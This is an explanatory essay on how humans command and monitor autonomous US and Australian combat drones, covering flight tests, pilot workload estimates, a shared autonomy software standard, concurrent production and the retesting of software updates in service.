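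A claim that a person is in control therefore depends on evidence of what that person can do, which tests with planted errors can provide. If crews fire at nearly everything the software labels a missile, the software is making the decision, even if the crew is officially in control.

### From human control to human command

Critics of autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that has never had an agreed definition. A UN group of experts now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. International talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding rules. In November 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, after some rejected the word "negotiate", according to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that draws on Reuters and other news reports.

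Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with meaningful human command, in which people set a machine's purpose and limits and let it work out the details. Many Western armed forces already lead people this way and call it "mission command". The proposal relies on the distinction between command and control in military doctrine. A commander has authority, bears responsibility and decides what a force should achieve, while control is the narrower task of making sure subordinates carry out orders.

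They describe four tasks for the commander: establishing the intent, assigning roles, setting rules and limits, and monitoring progress. For the Patriot in 2003, the intent might have been to protect troops from ballistic missiles without endangering the thousands of friendly flights overhead. The commander could have assigned headquarters to check any lone track against the wider air picture. The rules could have forbidden automatic fire near the routes aircraft used to return to base. Monitoring might have led commanders to change the rules for every battery after the first shootdown, ten days before the second.

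This lets people use their judgment when they have time to, and it fits Directive 3000.09. But the comparison with human subordinates is weak. A good officer has a duty to use initiative when orders don't fit the situation. A lieutenant who knows that friendly jets are coming home might doubt that a lone "missile" from their direction is real. Software will take the returning jets into account only if someone has programmed or trained it to, and if a rule leaves out something obvious to any human, people may not notice the omission until it kills someone.

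A commander also can't punish or retrain software the way an army disciplines a careless officer, though developers can change it. The commander would have to answer for decisions the machine makes after the order, including some that nobody could have predicted. It seems fair to hold commanders responsible only if they have good evidence of how the weapon will interpret their orders in the conditions they expect. Meaningful human command would therefore need more testing than close control does, because nobody may be able to catch the mistakes that the tests miss.

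## Fielding uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters

The US Air Force wants people to give its collaborative combat aircraft broad orders and monitor what they do, rather than control them from moment to moment. Slides from its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* briefing describe the jets as "battle managed" rather than "flown".

The first two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. The Y marks a prototype, and production aircraft won't have it. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in July 2026 that the first batch will all carry weapons and that later ones could carry sensors and perhaps jammers (C4ISRNET, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, 2026). The Air Force plans to pair the uncrewed aircraft with the F-22 before any other fighter.

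### From the pilot's order to the aircraft's turn

Before the prototypes were ready, the Air Force and its contractors practised with an older General Atomics jet drone, the MQ-20 Avenger. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed one over Nevada, a flight described in FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* and TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. In such flights, an order passes through roughly these steps:

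1. The pilot picks an order on a tablet, such as "patrol this area".
2. A computer module in the fighter, which can run other companies' software, passes the order to a radio.
3. A data link carries the order to the uncrewed aircraft.
4. Autonomy software aboard that aircraft selects a matching skill, such as patrolling, and works out the headings, speeds and turns.
5. The aircraft sends back messages about what it is doing, and the pilot lets it continue or changes the order.

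A "patrolling" status message confirms that the order arrived, but not that the software interpreted it as the pilot intended. If the software misinterprets an order, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in the 20 seconds before the pilot next looks at the tablet. Designers could reduce this danger by having the aircraft send its planned route before flying it.

However, sending more messages can make an aircraft easier to detect. FlightGlobal reports that the F-22 has older communications equipment than the F-35 and keeps its radio emissions very limited to stay hidden. Broad orders suit such an aircraft because they need fewer transmissions. But if the uncrewed aircraft also reports less often, the pilot will take longer to discover a mistake.

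The fighter pilot also shares control of the uncrewed aircraft with others. In the Air Force's slides, maintenance crews launch the aircraft, air traffic controllers or the autonomy software handle it near the airfield, several kinds of aircraft can direct it in battle, and command centres keep track of the whole fleet. Each change of controller is a handoff between people, with the same risk that both think the other has control. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* recommends giving control to the mission leader in the air when orders must change quickly, and to command centres when many aircraft must concentrate on one objective. A single mission could need both arrangements, so crews would have to practise switching between them.

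### A shared standard for autonomy software

The Air Force buys the aircraft and the autonomy software separately. To make them work together, it requires both to follow a government-owned standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. With a common standard, the autonomy software can, for example, send the command to fly north at 8,000 metres in the same form to any aircraft that follows the standard, and the aircraft's own software sets the throttle and control surfaces to carry it out.

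A shared standard saves a lot of work. Without one, fitting six companies' programs to two aircraft would take 12 separate jobs. With one, engineers fit each program and each aircraft to the standard once, which takes eight jobs. A third aircraft would add six jobs without the standard but only one with it. The Air Force also wants to avoid depending on a single supplier, since a company that owned the only compatible software could charge what it liked.

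In February 2026, the Air Force announced that software from RTX Collins was flying on the YFQ-42 and software from Shield AI on the YFQ-44. In the announcement, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the colonel in charge of the portfolio said this proved the service was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". But the announcement described each company's software on a different aircraft, so it is better evidence that two companies can follow the standard than that one program works equally well on both jets. An agent that has learned to time its turns on one aircraft may turn too late on another that handles differently, even if every message between the software and the aircraft is correct.

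### What the control tests disclosed

The four-hour flight of a YFQ-42A, also announced in February, used Collins's Sidekick software and a single operator on the ground. According to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026), the aircraft carried out precise commands throughout. Collins said it performed various combat-relevant tasks. The accounts don't give the number of orders or how often the operator had to correct the aircraft, so the flight's length is evidence of endurance more than of teamwork.

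Airforce Technology reported that in a test at Edwards Air Force Base, an F-35 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone for 3.5 hours from the cockpit of a parked jet. Orders went from a tablet to the drone's autonomy software over radio links, some beyond line of sight. Keeping the jet on the ground was a sensible way to check the connection without risking a second aircraft, but the test shows very little about workload because the pilot didn't have to fly.

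In February, an F-22 pilot had to fly while directing an MQ-20 drone. The drone followed waypoints, flew patrol patterns and carried out simulated attacks on airborne threats, and the two aircraft exchanged messages throughout. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force Test* reports that this flight used software running on the F-22 instead of the tablet used the previous October. But the flight's interface, Autonodyne's Bashi, ran on a tablet in the F-35 test, so the pilot may still have had a tablet.

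D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44 flew beside crewed fighters over the summer, but those fighters did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. The Air Force named six organisations that took part and said that the results would guide further software work and developmental testing. Singsit (2026) notes in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that it did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated combat tasks or whose autonomy software was running. The flight therefore established that a pilot in a moving F-22 can command one of the new jets. Determining whether the arrangement helped the pilot would require a record of the pilot's orders, corrections and workload.

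### Missile shots in America and Australia

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target. In November, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay over a Navy range in California. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reports that this target was also digital. Before the shot, the team flew the aircraft with inert missiles without releasing them. According to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, those flights checked the aircraft's handling, the data link to the weapon and whether the aircraft carried out the operator's commands exactly.

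Shots at digital targets are a good test of whether the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and whether an order to fire gets through, but a much weaker test of whether the team can find and follow a real aircraft. The test pilot in War on the Rocks expects that an agent could one day control the jet from engine start to the return to base, except for choosing targets and using weapons.

Australia has gone further with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there with the Royal Australian Air Force. In December 2025, an MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile. The crew of an F/A-18F Super Hornet found and tracked the target and shared the data from their aircraft. An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar surveillance aircraft supervised the MQ-28 and authorised the shot.

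A real target made this a harder test than either American shot. The division of work also has an advantage, because the Wedgetail's operator could in principle use its own radar to check the Super Hornet's track, whereas the Patriot crews in 2003 couldn't easily check theirs against a second source. But the aircrews found the target and made the decisions. Although it was only one success, the shot is good evidence that an uncrewed jet can carry a missile to the right place on request. It is weak evidence of how well the jet's agent would judge a situation by itself.

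The MQ-28 then joined Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific, from 22 June to 1 July 2026. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* lists F-35s, F-15EXs and several kinds of radar and support aircraft that also took part. American operators worked on the MQ-28's missions, although the aircraft isn't officially part of the US programme. Pacific Air Forces promised in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* to keep a human in the loop for "all critical decisions", but didn't list those decisions. Firing a missile is presumably one, and flying towards an enemy who may then have to shoot might be another.

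### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

In each of the American control tests, one person directed one aircraft. The Air Force will want each person to direct more than one, because directing a single drone adds to a pilot's work and brings only a few more missiles.

Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can handle "fan-out". For a pilot who also has a fighter to fly, a rough estimate is:

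number of aircraft = spare attention × (time to direct + time left alone) ÷ time to direct

Suppose each aircraft needs 10 seconds of the pilot's attention and can then operate without her for 110 seconds. On the way to battle, the pilot can spare 30 percent of her attention, so she can direct 0.3 × 120 ÷ 10 = 3.6 aircraft, or three in practice. Once the fighting starts, she can spare only 10 percent, and each aircraft can operate without her for only 20 seconds. Her capacity falls to 0.1 × 30 ÷ 10 = 0.3 aircraft, so she can't properly direct even one. The aircraft must continue under their earlier orders, or somebody else must take over.

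The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the aircraft need orders one at a time. If four need orders at once, the last one waits 30 seconds and flies 7.5 kilometres in that time. Better agents can raise the number by operating longer without orders, but their mistakes then also go unnoticed for longer.

Several people with relevant experience consider pilot workload a serious problem. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, warned in 2022 that directing drones could overwhelm pilots. She argued that the drones' value in combat would depend mainly on how well they team with people, rather than on their weapons and sensors (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). SlashGear cites a General Atomics vice president who admitted that it is really hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons.

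The US Army has had similar trouble in helicopters. Major General Cain Baker, who commands its aviation centre, said in October 2026 that pilots should not be given multiple iPads and data feeds. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, he compares drones with the crews of the scout helicopters that used to fly ahead of him. Those crews didn't call him every two seconds, because they knew how to manoeuvre around a threat and what he needed to know. The agents have to learn the same things, which is hard because they lack the training that the scouts shared with him.

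Participants in Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator study each directed four drones, but the study was about trust and didn't look for the largest number a pilot could manage. A test to find that number would give the same pilots one, two and four aircraft in similar missions and count bad orders, unnoticed drone errors and mistakes pilots made flying their own jets. The useful limit is the point at which adding another aircraft makes the whole team perform worse, which may come well before a pilot complains of being overloaded.

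### The Experimental Operations Unit and Emerald Flag

The Air Force has given much of the work of finding such limits to the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Its members try out prototypes and develop tactics while engineers are still changing the aircraft. In a July 2026 exercise at nearby Creech Air Force Base, they serviced and refuelled YFQ-44As, armed them with inert missiles and relaunched them. They also flew the aircraft in simulated scenarios and measured how much equipment and support they would need at remote bases. The Air Force's operational test centre sent people to observe and collect data, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026).

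Involving operators this early is much better than handing them a finished product. It also lets testers see practical problems, such as a slow refuelling procedure, while they are cheap to fix. But a specialised unit will soon know the aircraft far better than an ordinary squadron does, so the Air Force will still need operational tests with typical users.

The manuals are also incomplete. The War on the Rocks pilot has reviewed three draft volumes of flying procedures for these aircraft and knows of no guidance for operators on judging whether an agent's surprising behaviour is clever or a malfunction. He proposes a manual for any aircraft that uses the shared software. It would rate tasks by their difficulty for the agent and factor the operator's available attention into the risk. A commander might then allow an unfamiliar manoeuvre on a quiet patrol but forbid it when the pilot is busy.

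In early December 2026, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for Emerald Flag. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, describe it as the first large exercise for either model. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had said in September that the drones would join older and newer fighters in a practice offensive against enemy air power. He expected small steps like this to build "intangibles like trust in the CCA". He also wanted to learn whether the radio and the button for designating a target worked.

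The exercise could produce useful evidence about trust if the unit measures trust as well as building it. For example, pilots could predict how a drone will respond to each order, and testers could compare those predictions with its flight path. It would be a warning sign if confident pilots predicted badly.

Kendall thinks most of the learning should happen in simulators with human pilots, because they allow many more trials than live exercises. He said that in simulated battles, the pilots with collaborative combat aircraft were "beating the crap out of the guys without them" and losing no crewed fighters. This is encouraging, but he gave no figures, and the result depends on how faithfully the simulated drones follow orders and how cleverly the simulated enemy responds. He worried that the Air Force might treat early setbacks in live exercises as an excuse to back away.

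### Buying before the testing is finished

The programme has so far continued despite the crash of a YFQ-42A shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026, which injured no one. Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, reported that General Atomics traced the crash to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. YFQ-42A flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes. The Air Force ordered production ten weeks after the crash, four months ahead of schedule.

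| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June 2026 | Air Force announces production contracts for both models |
| July 2026 | First missile shot by either model |
| Early October 2026 | F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A in flight |
| December 2026 | First large exercise |
| Summer 2027 | Planned choice of the main autonomy software |
| End of the decade | More than 150 aircraft |
| 2032 | At least 500 aircraft |

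The Air Force therefore committed to production before an F-22 pilot had directed either jet in flight, and about a year before it expects to choose the software that will fly them. It did this deliberately, writing in its slides that "schedule is sacred" and "concurrency is expected". Concurrency means building aircraft while testing continues.

Concurrency makes more sense for these aircraft than for a crewed fighter, because a crash is less likely to kill anyone and engineers can replace the agent later without rebuilding the aircraft. But testing may show that teaming requires new hardware. If pilots need a better display or a more secure radio link, the Air Force will have to refit every aircraft it has already bought. Flights with one company's agent are also only indirect evidence about another's, so much of what testers learn before summer 2027 may concern software that loses the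 competition.

Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) describes how that competition works. Six companies can win software licences over six years, and three of them started work immediately on the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force will pay the full fee only for software that gives it a useful combat capability and reflects operators' feedback, which gives companies a reason to listen to pilots. However, pilots may give good reviews to an agent they overtrust, so the Air Force should also check how often pilots catch the agent's mistakes.

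The Air Force has little room for delay in reaching its goal of 500 aircraft. If it has 150 at the end of the decade, it will need another 350 within two or three years. It eventually wants about 1,000. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* reaches the same total by combining 500 collaborative combat aircraft with 500 cheaper drones of another type. Congress has not yet approved the $996.5 million that the Air Force requested to start buying collaborative combat aircraft in fiscal 2027, and temporary funding for the government runs out on 11 December. Meanwhile, General Atomics has been building aircraft with its own money.

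### Monitoring and retesting in service

Both halves of the team will keep changing after squadrons receive the aircraft. Six companies' programs, two uncrewed jets and the five crewed fighters that the Air Force has considered pairing with them make 60 possible combinations, not counting software versions. The shared standard makes these combinations easier to create, but testers still have to check whether each one works.

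Rerunning old simulated missions after an update would let testers concentrate real flights on the orders that the new version responds to differently. The April crash shows why these reruns should also cover updates to the ordinary software underneath the agent. Firing a missile changes an aircraft's weight and balance, so an autopilot update might be safe on a routine flight but dangerous just after a shot.

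Crews need retesting too. Kendall recalled that after a flight in an AI-controlled F-16, testers could run a million simulations overnight, adjust the software and fly again the next day. At that pace, squadron pilots would be working with a version of the agent they had never flown with. Before a major update reaches the squadron, some ordinary pilots should try to predict how the new version will respond to familiar orders. If their predictions are worse than before, pilots need practice with the new version, even if the agent has improved. The same check would help when new pilots replace experienced ones.

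A large fleet can reveal faults that tests miss. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 missions, testers who run 230 missions will probably not see it. In a fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly two missions a week, it will happen about once a week, but someone has to record it and recognise it as a fault. Because the aircraft share software, a bad update can also affect all of them at once.

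Releasing updates gradually limits that danger. Suppose the Air Force installs an update on 20 aircraft that together fly 40 missions a week, and the update causes a fault in one mission in 50. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is about 55 percent in the first week (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) and 96 percent within four weeks. In a war, commanders may not be able to wait four weeks, so they need a way to return quickly to the previous version.

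An agent can also become outdated because its surroundings change. For instance, an aircraft that jams enemy radars may be in perfect mechanical condition but rely on data about radars that the enemy has since modified. Hayhurst and colleagues propose that units report the combat readiness of the data in their uncrewed aircraft, so that commanders can see how much risk they are taking. The War on the Rocks pilot recommends comparing what an agent is likely to encounter on a given day with what it has trained on.

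Britain has put duties of this kind into JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 and which covers AI across the armed forces. The rules apply throughout a system's life, from planning to disposal, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Each major part of the ministry must also have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Unlike the US directive on autonomous weapons, JSP 936 covers unarmed systems too, so a British version of ARTUµ would fall under it. However, it leaves individual programmes to decide how reliable their systems must be.

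Gradual increases in the aircraft's independence may be the hardest changes to monitor. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi told senators in May 2026 that "a robot fighter" will one day be better than a crewed one, according to NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots*. Officials expect pilots to supervise the aircraft closely at first and the aircraft to take on more independent roles later. If a pilot who used to approve each turn towards an enemy now approves only the general plan, she has a different job, even if the software is the same. Tests of the old arrangement can't establish how well she will do it.
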